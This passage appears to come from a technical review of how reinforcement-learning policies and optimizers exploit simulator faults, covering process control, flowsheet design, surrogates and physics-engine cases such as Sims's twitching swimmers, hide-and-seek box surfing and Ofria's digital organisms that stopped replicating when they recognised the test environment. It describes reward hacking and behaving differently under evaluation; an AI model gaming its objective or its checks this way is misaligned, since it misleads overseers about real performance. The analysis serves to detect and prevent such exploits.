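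If failure carries no penalty, a policy gains by failing whenever the discounted future reward is negative. A tracking reward like PC-Gym's can never exceed zero, so ending the run early is at least as good as continuing. A profit-based reward is safer, except during a start-up. If a plant loses 1 unit a minute for 200 minutes and then earns 2 units a minute for 400 minutes, the full run makes a profit of 600 units. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the run's value at the start is about −60, and a policy could gain by failing immediately.

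*Reward Redesign*, the documentation of a project that trains driving policies in the traffic simulator SUMO, describes a reward that created this incentive. The reward averaged about −0.5 a step over runs of 5,000 steps, so a full run totaled about −2,500, while a collision ended the run with a penalty of 1. The agent learned to crash early. Discounting would not have prevented this, since even with a discount factor of 0.99 a full run would have totaled about −50. A collision is a legitimate event in a traffic model, unlike a solver failure, but in both cases the agent benefits from ending the run when the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalties it avoids.

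The project fixed this by making every reward zero or positive, so that ending a run early forfeits future reward. If the running cost c in the plant example never exceeds 2 a minute, the reward per minute could be (2 − c)/2. A running cost of 1 then earns 0.5 a minute, so finishing the run earns 300 and failing at minute 50 earns 25. This works well for runs of fixed length, but if a run ends when a batch is complete, positive rewards can teach the policy to delay completion.

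The project also tried reporting collisions as interruptions. The learning algorithm then adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. After a solver failure, little data supports this estimate, because no training run continues from the failed state. If the estimate is too high, training again favors failure.

### Runs that continue after a failure

Repeating the last valid values after a solver failure lets training continue, but it can also extend a temporarily high reward for the rest of the run. In a hypothetical example, a plant earns 10 a minute in steady operation, and the policy can briefly earn 16 a minute by draining a storage tank. If the solver fails during the draining and the code repeats the last measurements and reward for the remaining 550 minutes, the policy earns 8,800 over that period, compared with 5,500 in steady operation.

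Running the solver again at the next interval doesn't necessarily end the freeze. A deterministic simulator that starts from the same stored state and receives the same action will fail in the same way, so the policy can prolong the freeze by repeating its action. The code can remove the incentive by assigning zero reward to held intervals if the reward is a profit, or the highest running cost if the reward is a cost.

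Retrying with looser tolerances makes the simulator least accurate where its equations are hardest to solve. Suppose the solver normally closes the mass balance to one part in a million but accepts one part in a thousand on a second attempt. With a feed of 100 moles per second, the permitted error grows from 0.0001 to 0.1 moles per second, or 360 moles an hour that the simulator could count as product. That is 0.1% of the feed, enough to account for a fifth of a claimed 0.5% improvement in yield.

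A retry is much safer if it keeps the original tolerance and uses shorter steps, a new starting estimate or another algorithm. The extra computation is usually manageable because it applies only to failed steps. If 1% of steps fail and each retry takes ten times as long as a normal step, training takes 10% longer.

Some code might instead repair a failed step by silently replacing the action, for example by halving a heater setting until the solver converges. In the SUMO project, the simulator's safety checks overrode the agent's speed command in 99.1% of steps, and the agent learned to accelerate all the time and rely on SUMO to brake. A policy trained with silent repairs could similarly learn to request far too much heat, and the plant would have no code to correct it.

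Discarding failed runs biases the comparison between policies. Suppose cautious heating always earns 100, while aggressive heating earns 120 in 70% of runs and makes the solver fail in the other 30%. Discarding the failures makes aggressive heating appear to earn 120. If those failures coincided with real process problems that each deserved a reward of −200, its true average would be 24.

Discarding a failed step is reasonable when the failure has nothing to do with the action. Van Kalmthout and colleagues lost contact with Aspen Plus in 0.2% of simulations, far more often than it reported a convergence error. A penalty for a dropped connection would only add noise. But the programmer must check that the connection drops at random, because a difficult calculation could also run long enough to cause a timeout.

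### Penalties that close off sound regions

The obvious answer to deliberate failure is a very large penalty, but this can keep the policy away from conditions that suit the plant and merely trouble the solver. Suppose that in the 600-minute example, the policy could operate near a critical point at a cost of 0.95 a minute instead of 1. The plant would run perfectly well there, but the solver sometimes fails, on average halfway through the run. If a share p of runs fails, the expected cost is

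570(1 − p) + (285 + P)p

and the policy prefers the cheaper region only if this is below 600. With 1% of runs failing, any penalty below about 3,280 allows it. With 10% failing, the penalty must be below 585, and with 20% it must be below 435. Deterring a deliberate failure at minute 50 requires a penalty of about 550. The range of suitable penalties is therefore wide when failures are rare, very narrow at 10%, and empty at 20%.

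The non-negative reward has the same drawback. In a fixed-length run without discounting, it is equivalent to imposing the maximum cost for every remaining minute. If that maximum is 2 a minute, a failure at minute 50 carries an effective penalty of 1,100, which would keep the policy out of the lower-cost region even at a 10% failure rate. A more reliable solver is a better remedy than a carefully tuned penalty because it reduces both problems.

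Training can make the avoidance stronger than these figures suggest. An untrained policy changes its settings erratically, which causes many failures in a difficult region. It may learn to avoid that region before it is skilled enough to operate there, and then gather no further experience that could change this behavior.

### Failed flowsheets in process design

Several studies in which an agent designs a process by building a flowsheet one unit at a time, and a simulator evaluates the result, describe how they handle failures. Gao and Schweidtmann (2023) review this work in *Deep reinforcement learning for process design* and point out that it applies reinforcement learning to static problems. The simulator calculates a steady state, so the agent can't avoid later running costs by causing a failure. The studies can show how agents respond to failed calculations, but they are not evidence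 about dynamic control. Gao and Schweidtmann also note that standard agents cannot enforce constraints, so designers add penalties for violations to the reward, and an agent can outweigh these penalties with profit.

In *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to design a methyl acetate plant in DWSIM. The agent could add reactors, distillation columns, heat exchangers and recycles. It received a reward of zero for an unfinished flowsheet that converged, and for a finished one it received the product revenue minus the costs of feed, operation and investment. A failed simulation ended the episode with a reward of −10 million euros.

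To encourage exploration, the team also divided negative rewards by ten, but they didn't specify whether this applied to the failure penalty. If it did, the penalty was 1 million, and any finished flowsheet that lost more than 10 million scored worse than a failure. If it didn't, a flowsheet had to lose more than 100 million to score worse. Either way, a profitable flowsheet scored better than a failure, and the agent eventually learned to produce profitable ones.

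Learning was slow, however. During the first 3,500 episodes the agent mostly generated long, infeasible flowsheets, and Gao and colleagues report that it had difficulty learning from its failures. The fixed penalty probably contributed, since a flowsheet that almost converges receives the same −10 million as one that comes nowhere near converging. A second agent first trained for 10,000 episodes, about two hours, in a simpler and faster simulator. When it moved to DWSIM, its scores were mostly positive from the start, under the same penalty. The comparison uses only one learning curve per agent, but it suggests that training first in an easier simulator can reduce failures without a harsher penalty.

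*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (Göttl, Pirnay and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the opposite fault. The agent needed recycle streams to separate most of its mixtures, but a badly placed recycle could stop the simulation from converging. Göttl and colleagues describe a known challenge in which an agent punished for failed flowsheets may stop using recycles altogether.

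The agent receives no penalty for these failures. Before each decision, it searches a tree of possible action sequences. If a recycle destination makes the simulation diverge, the program removes that destination and searches again from the last workable point. If every destination fails, it also removes the decision that led there, and so on back up the tree. The policy network then trains on the search results and learns to give the removed actions a low probability.

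The agent rarely used recycles early in training but used them freely later, and Göttl and colleagues never saw it carry out an action that made the simulation diverge. In the best of their four test configurations, it separated 78.5% of the test mixtures completely. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which some dynamic simulators can do by saving and reloading that state. It also removes any recycle that the solver fails to converge, whether the recycle is impossible or sound.

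The same simulator contains a fallback that an agent can't exploit. If the agent sends a stream to a decanter but the liquid does not separate, the simulator splits the stream in half without changing its composition, so the agent pays for a decanter and gains no purity.

### Warnings counted as success

Van Kalmthout and colleagues trained a standard agent for 10,151 episodes in Aspen Plus to separate six hydrocarbons. Only 0.01% of the simulations ended in a convergence error, which the team took as a good sign that the agent chose solvable designs. But another 23.8% converged with warnings. That share was 35.4% for a second agent, which updated its networks four times per episode instead of once. If the standard agent ran five simulations per episode, which is plausible for this task, it encountered about five convergence errors and 12,000 results with warnings.

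The published reward is revenue minus annual cost and penalties. The penalties include 10 million euros for a flowsheet error and 5 million for each of four implausible conditions, such as a reboiler hotter than its heating steam. There is no penalty for a warning, so by this formula a warning did not lower the reward, although van Kalmthout and colleagues do not state outright how their code treated warnings.

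The low error rate is evidence that the agent did not learn to fail on purpose, even though the penalty for failure was small. Four columns in one of the team's reference designs cost 107 million euros a year, or about 27 million each, so a column that produced nothing saleable would have lost more than the penalty for a failed simulation. But the agent could also leave a stream unseparated, which carries no penalty in Midgley's earlier version of the task and is therefore better than failing.

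The warnings are harder to interpret, because van Kalmthout and colleagues do not break them down by type. Some may have been trivial, but others could have affected the profit considerably, because a stream earned revenue only if its purity reached 95%. In the same reference design, all five products have a purity of exactly 95.0%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point could determine whether a whole stream earns revenue.

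The second agent had more warnings and a higher average profit, 457 million euros compared with 384 million. The warnings may have concealed errors that raised the calculated profit, or the second agent may have designed better columns that were harder to calculate. Two training runs with different settings aren't enough to tell which is right. Solving the most profitable designs again until the warnings disappeared, and comparing the profits, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

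When a warning appears, the training program can retry the calculation at the original tolerance instead of automatically giving full reward or recording a failure. It then gives the reward only if the warning disappears or is of a type that an engineer has judged harmless. Penalizing every warning would be simpler, but in this study it would have affected about a quarter of all simulations and could have driven the agent away from many sound designs.

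### Surrogates that hide convergence failures

Engineers can avoid failed steps by training the policy on a surrogate, a fast model fitted to the original simulator's results. A neural-network surrogate returns an answer for any input, including inputs for which the original simulator found no solution. A surrogate fitted only to converged runs contains no information about where those failures occurred.

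Suppose a column needs 10 megawatts of heat at 4 bar, 9 at 3 bar and 8 at 2 bar, and every simulation below 2 bar fails. A surrogate trained on the converged results might continue the trend and predict 7 megawatts at 1 bar. An optimizer minimizing heat would then choose 1 bar, where the original model fails and cannot confirm or correct the prediction. A policy trained on the surrogate can make the same error, and no failure during training would reveal it.

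Bubel, Seidel and Bortz (2025), in *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns*, warn that an optimizer using a surrogate may find its best point where the rigorous model has no feasible solution, but they did not find this to be a dominant problem in their own study. Their steady-state surrogate covers many three-component mixtures. They describe running 100 column simulations for each of 167,221 mixtures, which would make 16.7 million, but their final data set has about 2.5 million results. They do not say how many of the missing simulations failed to converge.

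Bubel and colleagues' surrogate gives 95% intervals for product composition of about ±0.035 in mole fraction. These intervals don't protect against the gaps, because they were calibrated on converged simulations. A more direct check is to run the rigorous model at the surrogate's optimum. In a case study on separating acetone and chloroform, Bubel and colleagues used the surrogate's solutions as starting points for rigorous optimization. For one of the solvents they tested, these starting points led to designs with fewer column stages than 100 random starting points did.

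Bubel and colleagues also recommend a second model that predicts whether the rigorous simulation would be feasible. Heese, Walczak and colleagues (2019), in *Optimized data exploration applied to the simulation of a chemical process*, had already built such a classifier for two distillation columns in Chemasim, a simulator from the chemical company BASF. Chemasim does not fully report how far a failed calculation is from satisfying its equations, so the classifier learns only from the labels "valid" and "invalid". A valid result must both converge and meet a set of physical conditions. The program then runs more simulations, chosen partly from where the classifier's predictions are least certain, to improve the estimated boundary between valid and invalid results.

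Heese and colleagues gave every invalid run the worst value among the valid runs when training the separate model that predicts the quantity to be optimized. This removes the incentive to enter regions where the simulation fails, without introducing an extreme penalty. It can also lower the predictions for sound designs near the boundary, because a smooth model changes gradually from good values to bad ones. The classifier's labels come from the simulator, so the classifier will mark a workable operating condition as infeasible if the solver consistently fails there.

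## Physics-engine exploits in robotics and artificial life

Most of the process-control exploits described so far are constructed examples, but researchers who train simulated robots and creatures have documented real exploits. Their simulators use a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move and collide. Like a process simulator, it advances in finite time steps and must satisfy conditions that hold at every instant, such as solid objects not overlapping.

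Two collections contain most of the cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes from users of evolutionary algorithms, which copy high-scoring designs with random changes and discard the rest. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely. Many accounts come from the people who ran the experiments. But Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and neither collection reports the number of experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the collections can show how simulator exploits arise but not how common they are.

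Many of the anecdotes concern a badly chosen reward rather than a simulator error. Karl Sims, for example, scored simulated land creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, and the winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling over is physically realistic, so a perfect simulator would have produced the same result.

### Swimmers powered by integration error

In experiments published in 1994, Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design both the bodies and the controllers of creatures made of connected blocks. He scored the swimmers on their speed through simulated water. According to Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, the simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures rapidly twitched small body parts and travelled at unrealistic speeds, using energy that their simulated muscles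 had not supplied.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain why small parts worked best, but drag may be the reason. The simulated water resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and speed. A cube's area grows with the square of its side and its mass with the cube, so drag slows a small cube faster than a large one. Small parts therefore reach the stability limit of explicit Euler first. If the time step is three times a part's drag time constant, the method multiplies the part's velocity by −2, which reverses its motion and quadruples its kinetic energy. Real drag in still water can only remove energy. Larger blocks would still move normally at the same step length.

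How Sims first noticed the fault is unclear, although a block creature swimming at an impossible speed is easy to spot. His *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways. The simulator he described in 1994 used an adaptive Runge–Kutta method that estimated its own error. After he patched the faults, the creatures evolved physically possible ways of moving.

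Sims warned that evolution would inevitably find any energy leak in a simulator, even one caused by rounding. The search could be modest by modern standards. His typical runs tested between 12,000 and 24,000 creatures, each for about ten simulated seconds.

Another way to avoid errors in fast motion is to simulate only slow motion. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* lists a simulator by Lipson and Pollack that found each position by minimizing energy, and notes that they built real robots from the crawlers they evolved. This approach would rule out the twitching swimmers, but also any legitimate movement that depends on momentum.

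### Energy from collisions

An engine that checks for collisions only at the end of each step may find that two bodies already overlap. It then pushes them apart, and this correction can add energy. Suppose the engine treats an overlap of depth d as a compressed spring of stiffness κ. Compressing a real spring that far takes work of ½κd². A body that crosses the surface between two checks has done none of this work, but the engine still pushes it out with the full force. At speed v and step length h, the overlap can reach vh, so the free energy can reach

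½κv²h²

Doubling the step length quadruples it.

Sims scored his jumping creatures on height, and some learned to strike the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered a collision error and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that he patched this too, but they do not describe the repair. His 1994 simulator shortened a time step when necessary to keep new overlaps below a tolerance.

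In later work by Cheney and colleagues, an evolutionary algorithm designed soft robots made of many cells. To save computing time, the simulator's time step depended on the number of cells, with longer steps for smaller robots. The algorithm then produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at ground contact and changed the rule for setting the time step.

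In this case, the optimizer controlled a quantity that determined the simulator's accuracy. A process policy can have similar influence. For instance, Thermo-Calc's simulator sets its step length mainly from temperature changes, which a policy that controls a heater can affect.

Reinforcement learning has produced similar behaviour. In 2020, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the wall at a corner, which required just the right angle. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulated agents could apply a force to themselves without touching the ground. The fault behind the surfing was therefore in how the environment converted actions into forces. Baker's team had stopped an earlier strategy,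 running away forever, by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for the surfing or the vanishing ramps.

Nathan Lambert's example is harder to diagnose. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* includes his video of HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. Lambert presents the behaviour as simulator exploitation but doesn't identify the fault, which could be in the integrator, the contact solver or something else. He also doesn't say how his team noticed it or describe a fix. The team had optimized the settings of the method used to train the policy. This suggests that better training can expose faults that weaker training on the same simulator would not, although a single example cannot establish it.

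A subtler collision fault affected navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared agents navigating to a given point in real rooms and in 3D-scanned replicas of the same rooms. Wong and colleagues report that some agents exploited a default setting that let them slide along a wall after hitting it. The correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 with this setting and 0.875 after the researchers tuned the collision response. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from simulation would explain 36% of the variation in real performance before the tuning and 77% after it. *Out of the Box* (2021), which tested a navigation system on a real robot in an office-like environment, cites the earlier study to explain why policies perform worse outside simulation, so it does not count as a second measurement.

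### Scores from invalid states

Feldt's 1997 experiment is the closest of these cases to process control. An evolutionary algorithm designed software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier by varying the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, the algorithm produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers.

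That was suspicious for such a difficult problem. The fault was in the simulator's force calculation, and Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. Enormous forces exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score for low stress. The clamped vapour pressure in the ethanol example similarly hides danger. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Feldt repaired the simulator, but his experience led to work on using evolution to find software bugs.

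An energy model can fail in the same way as a property package used outside its fitted range. William Punch and a group of physicists used a well-tested model of the forces between atoms to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next search found low-energy arrangements that violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A model that works for ordinary arrangements may need many such patches before it is safe to use in optimization.

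Policies can also exploit neural-network simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a policy entirely inside it. The policy scored highly by moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and it sometimes made fireballs disappear as they formed. Dharna and colleagues note that this is not part of the real game. The policy could also read the network's internal state, which gave it more ways to manipulate the simulation. A process surrogate can be exploitable even if the policy cannot read its internal state.

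The code around a simulator can also be at fault. In early experiments with StarCraft II, teams of agents learned to run outside the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over and won the battles. The reward rose as expected, and the researchers recognized the problem only when they looked at the agents' behaviour. They fixed it by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in program no longer intervened.

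### How far physics engines disagree

Physics engines can give very different results for the same commands. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared a real robot arm with seven combinations of simulator and engine. In separate experiments, the arm turned one joint, moved two joints repeatedly, and pushed a cube across a table. The team repeated each experiment 20 times and tracked the real arm to within a millimetre.

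Wong and colleagues quote this study's "pose errors" as 45.46 for the engine Newton and 133.61 for Bullet 2.78, without units. The figures are in metres, but each is the sum of the position errors at every time step in three scenes. These totals cannot give reliable average errors because the study's timing is inconsistent. It describes the first scene as lasting about six seconds and containing 120 control cycles at five per second, which would take 24 seconds.

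| Engine and simulator | One joint | Two joints | Cube | Total accumulated error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton in V-REP | 18.8 | 5.6 | 21.1 | 45.5 |
| Bullet in PyBullet | 18.4 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 45.5 |
| MuJoCo | 24.2 | 49.4 | 23.5 | 97.1 |
| Bullet 2.78 in V-REP | 27.4 | 81.2 | 25.0 | 133.6 |

Wong and colleagues conclude from the totals that the choice of contact solver affects accuracy, but the results for the separate scenes don't support that conclusion well. Newton and Bullet 2.78 differ by 88 metres in total, with 84 coming from the two scenes in which the arm moved without a cube to push and four from the cube scene.

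Settings probably explain part of the disagreement, since Collins and colleagues left most at their defaults. PyBullet and V-REP both offer versions of Bullet, but the total errors differ almost threefold. Collins and colleagues suggest the time step might be responsible, since it was 0.01 seconds in PyBullet and 0.05 seconds by default in V-REP. The time step can't be the whole explanation if Newton, which also ran in V-REP, used the same default and still matched PyBullet. Another engine, ODE, became unstable, and its accumulated error exceeded 10¹⁸ metres.

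The cube's movement gives clearer evidence about contact. The real cube moved 9.8 centimetres and hardly rotated. The simulated cube moved 11.4 centimetres in MuJoCo and 8.7 in Bullet 2.83, but tipped over by 90 degrees in both. In PyBullet, which simulated the arm's movement well, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. A reward for the distance moved would not have reflected the false rotation, just as a reward for product flow would not reflect a false composition.

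Repeated simulations hardly varied, so a policy could learn to reproduce any of these errors that raised its reward.

### The same faults in a process simulator

| Fault | Documented in robotics or artificial life | Constructed process example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | Swimmers gain speed by twitching small parts | One Euler step gives a reactor yield above the true maximum |
| Solver error | A collision correction throws a creature into the air | A failed flash reports vapour that no heat produced |
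| Invalid state | An enormous braking force rolls over to zero | A clamped vapour pressure hides an overpressure |

The resemblance between contact and flash calculations goes beyond the fact that both can fail. Let g be the gap between two rigid bodies and F the force pushing them apart. Ideal contact requires

g ≥ 0, F ≥ 0, gF = 0

so a force can act only when the gap is closed. For liquid and vapour in a flash drum, let V be the amount of vapour and s = 1 − ΣKᵢxᵢ. The corresponding conditions are

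V ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, Vs = 0

When vapour is present, the products Kᵢxᵢ are its mole fractions and add up to one, so s is zero. When the drum contains only liquid, V is zero and s can be positive. For the cooled feed in the flash example, s was 0.125, so a simulator that keeps reporting vapour from it violates Vs = 0. Similarly, a body that sinks into the floor violates g ≥ 0. In both cases, the optimizer can benefit from a state that the exact equations forbid.

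A collision correction usually acts only briefly because it throws the overlapping bodies apart, but a false phase split can last as long as the policy holds the temperature and pressure steady.

### Why a plant exploit could be harder to notice

A robot that flies or passes through a wall is visibly wrong, but a 2% gain in yield in a process simulator looks like success, and the false mole fraction behind it is one number among thousands. The published robotics cases probably favour conspicuous failures because they are easier to notice. Wall sliding is an exception, where comparison with real rooms showed how much the collision setting mattered.

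Even in the plant, a missing gain may take a while to detect. Suppose yield varies between batches with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the simulator predicts a two-point improvement. An engineer would need about 18 batches under each policy before the predicted gain was twice the standard error of the comparison. A better catalyst introduced during the trial could hide the policy's failure entirely.

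Exploits that depend on fast vibration are less likely in a plant model, unless the integrator uses one long step per action. Sims's controllers updated twice in every simulation step, so they could reverse a force as fast as the integrator could respond. The process policies described earlier act only every 25 seconds or every five minutes, and one action may span many integration steps. Large vessels also smooth out rapid changes in temperature and composition.

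In a related argument about robots, Lambert writes that physical systems respond far more slowly than computers, and that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour. In a process plant, slow dynamics limit only exploits that need fast action. A missing azeotrope or a mismatch between two enthalpy models can reward a policy for keeping its settings constant, and damping makes it easier to hold the plant at those settings.

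### Training across varied simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator. Wong and colleagues distinguish visual randomization, which varies features such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which varies friction, payloads and delays. The idea dates to at least 1995, when researchers in evolutionary robotics added sensor noise so that controllers would not become too specialized to their simulator.

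The policy usually maximizes its average reward across the versions. Suppose an exploit gains a points in a fraction q of them and loses b points in the rest. It still pays if

qa > (1 − q)b

Randomization therefore works best when an exploit fails badly in simulator versions without the fault. If the exploit does not reduce reward in those versions, training still rewards it whenever q, the probability of drawing a version with the fault, is above zero.

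Varying a process simulator's feed or heat-transfer coefficients does not remove an integration fault that all the variants share. An engineer can also vary the step length, integrator, solver tolerance and starting K-values. Property parameters can be drawn from their uncertainty ranges, or the engineer can switch between suitable property packages. Some variants should use accurate settings, because coarse solvers may all share the same error.

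The batch reactor with the false yield shows the limits of this approach. Suppose each training run uses explicit Euler with a randomly chosen 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps per control interval. One policy completes the reaction in a single interval, and another spreads it evenly over ten. Both would yield 36.8% in the real reactor.

| Steps per interval | Yield, reaction in one interval | Yield, reaction over ten intervals |
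|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 37.5% |

Fast heating still appears 16 percentage points better on average, mostly because of the one version with a single step. The policy would incur substantial extra heating costs for a benefit that doesn't exist. Scoring each policy by its worst version reduces the false advantage to less than one point. Using an accurate integrator in every version would remove almost all of it.

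A policy that can infer which version of a simulator it is running in can also use an exploit selectively. Self-copying programs did something like this in a digital evolution experiment, where Charles Ofria tried to remove mutants that replicated faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment that always supplied the same inputs, and the programs that survived were ones that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Randomizing the inputs to match the normal environment helped, but programs that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time could still pass the test by chance. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. A process policy with a memory of past measurements might similarly learn to recognize a coarse time step from the plant's response.

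Randomization can also make learning harder. Suppose the reward varies between simulator versions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a change to the policy raises the average reward by one point. If the old and new policies run in independently chosen versions, each needs about 800 episodes before the improvement is twice its standard error. Testing both in the same versions removes much of this noise.

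The resulting policy may also be too cautious. If three property packages predict that meeting a purity limit takes 8, 9 and 10 megawatts of heat, a policy that cannot tell them apart must use 10 to be safe. If the plant needs only 8, the policy uses 25% more heat than necessary. Including an unsuitable package, such as Peng–Robinson for methanol and water, could increase this waste without making the training more realistic.

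Some robotics methods directly avoid behaviour that is poorly simulated. Collins and colleagues describe a method by Koos and colleagues that optimizes both a controller's performance in simulation and how well it is predicted to transfer to the robot, based on a model fitted to earlier robot tests. Collins and colleagues object that such methods require data from the real robot and confine the simulator to what it already calculates accurately. That restriction could also keep a process policy from practising start-ups, as could a strict limit on the fitted range.

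### Physics that every version leaves out

Randomizing a model's parameters does not add phenomena that the model leaves out. If no version of a distillation simulator includes foaming, every version may reward a vapour flow that would fill the real column with foam. Agreement between the versions would then create false confidence. Random disturbances might make the policy more cautious in general but would not teach it how foam builds up or how to recover from it.

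The alternative is to find the physics that matters most for the task and fit it to measurements. In robotics, that physics is often contact. Collins and colleagues concluded that simulators handled the arm's own movement well but still needed considerable work on interactions between objects. In the navigation result, changing the collision response alone greatly improved the prediction of real performance, which supports a targeted repair. Wong and colleagues also cite an assembly task in which adding noise and interpolation to the model of actuator timing raised real-world success from 0% to 50%.

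Their comparison for pushing objects is less conclusive. A learned simulator with built-in physics, combined with an additional transfer technique, succeeded in 75% of real trials, compared with 30% for another system. The two systems differ in more than their physics, so better contact modelling may not explain the whole gain.

For a process policy, the equivalent is to refit the simulator to measurements at the conditions the policy reaches, then continue training. This addresses errors that randomization would only spread over a range. Refitting takes laboratory time, and the engineer may have to repeat it because a retrained policy can move to conditions nobody has measured.

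Training on real equipment removes the simulator, but a policy can still exploit the scoring method. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used evolution to configure a physical circuit as a 25-kilohertz oscillator. Some circuits instead acted as radio receivers and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a high score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Similarly, if a plant analyser samples product purity at predictable times, a policy could improve the purity just before each sample and let it fall afterwards.

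## Evidence from process optimization and process control

The nearest documented case in process engineering involves a conventional optimizer, a program that searches for the best fixed design or operating point of a simulated plant. It doesn't learn a policy or respond to measurements, but it can still exploit calculation errors that make a solution look better than it is. Barton reports that in natural gas liquefaction, the optimizer arrived at different designs when the heat exchanger calculation was coarser, which were infeasible in more accurate models.

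### How a coarse curve hides a crossing

Barton's example is the PRICO process, which liquefies natural gas with a single circulating refrigerant made of nitrogen and light hydrocarbons. A compressor raises the refrigerant's pressure, and a cooler brings it back to roughly ambient temperature. The refrigerant then passes through the main heat exchanger alongside the natural gas. At the cold end, a valve lowers its pressure, which cools it further, and it flows back through the exchanger to cool the natural gas and the incoming refrigerant. The optimizer chooses the pressures and refrigerant mixture that minimize compressor power.

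Inside the exchanger, heat must flow from hot to cold at every point. To check this, engineers plot two composite curves of temperature against heat transferred, one combining all the hot streams and the other all the cold streams. The hot curve must stay above the cold curve along its whole length. In his doctoral thesis, *Use of Optimization in Evaluation and Design of Liquefaction Processes*, Austbø (2015) explains that the relevant exchanger models in HYSYS rely on energy balances, which hold even if the curves cross, so the user has to compare the curves separately. HYSYS calculates points on the curves by dividing each stream into segments, and interpolates linearly between them.

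Suppose the hot curve lies 2 kelvin above the cold one at both ends of a segment, but the cold curve bulges 3 kelvin above the straight line between those points. In the middle of the segment, the hot side is then 1 kelvin colder than the cold side. No exchanger could transfer heat from the hot side to the cold side there, yet the calculated difference is 2 kelvin throughout.

For a smooth curve, the largest error of a straight segment is

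h²|T″| / 8

where h is the heat transferred in the segment and T″ is the second derivative of temperature with respect to heat. Using four times as many segments therefore cuts the 3-kelvin error to about 0.2 kelvin. Accuracy improves more slowly where a stream starts or finishes boiling, because the slope of its curve changes abruptly. If the slope changes by s inside a segment, the error can reach hs/4, which only halves when the segments halve.

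Barton's model avoids the abrupt changes by dividing each stream where boiling or condensation begins and ends. One simulation used 20 segments for the two-phase part of each stream and five on either side. The model checks every corner of the resulting curves, so it detects any crossing between the straight-line approximations, but it can still miss a crossing between the true curves. The optimizer may therefore solve the approximate problem correctly and return an impossible design, and a tighter solver tolerance would not prevent this.

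The search for low power leads directly to this weak point, because heat transfer across a large temperature difference wastes work. *Constraint handling in stochastic optimization algorithms for natural gas liquefaction processes* points out that near-optimal designs have small temperature differences and need accurate temperature profiles. In the best design in Austbø's thesis, the temperature difference fell to the permitted minimum of 2 kelvin at five points. An error of a kelvin or two there determines whether the design is possible, though it would hardly matter in an exchanger with 20 kelvin to spare.

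Barton does not quantify how far the coarse designs violated the constraint or how much power they appeared to save. The same slide reports a 17.5% reduction in compressor power for an exchanger of unchanged size, but this figure compares the optimized design with the starting design and does not measure the discretization error. *Optimization of single mixed-refrigerant natural gas liquefaction processes described by nondifferentiable models* (Watson, Vikse and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same group, reports that the optimization remained reliable with highly accurate cooling curves. Engineers therefore do not have to accept coarse curves to make the optimizer converge.

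### Ten segments or a hundred

A second group provides more detail on how the grid can move an optimum. Wahl and Løvseth, in *Formulating the optimization problem when using sequential quadratic programming*, optimized the PRICO process in HYSYS with four versions of the exchanger. They divided each stream into about 10 or 100 segments, equally spaced in either temperature or heat. For each formulation they started 100 runs from random points, and they compared the results with the best known solution for that version:

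| Segments per stream | Suction pressure | Discharge pressure | Total refrigerant flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, equal temperature steps | 5.1 bar | 14.7 bar | 4.2 kmol/s |
| 10, equal heat steps | 3.1 bar | 12.1 bar | 3.3 kmol/s |
| 100, equal temperature steps | 3.1 bar | 12.4 bar | 3.3 kmol/s |
| 100, equal heat steps | 3.1 bar | 12.3 bar | 3.3 kmol/s |

Three versions agree closely, but the coarse grid with equal temperature steps gives a different plant, with 27% more refrigerant and a compression ratio of 2.9 instead of 4.0. The hot streams cool from 25 to −155 °C, so each of the ten steps covers 18 kelvin, while the constraint requires the curves to stay at least 1.2 kelvin apart. A boiling refrigerant can absorb a great deal of heat within one step, where the grid has no points. Steps of equal heat place more points in such regions.

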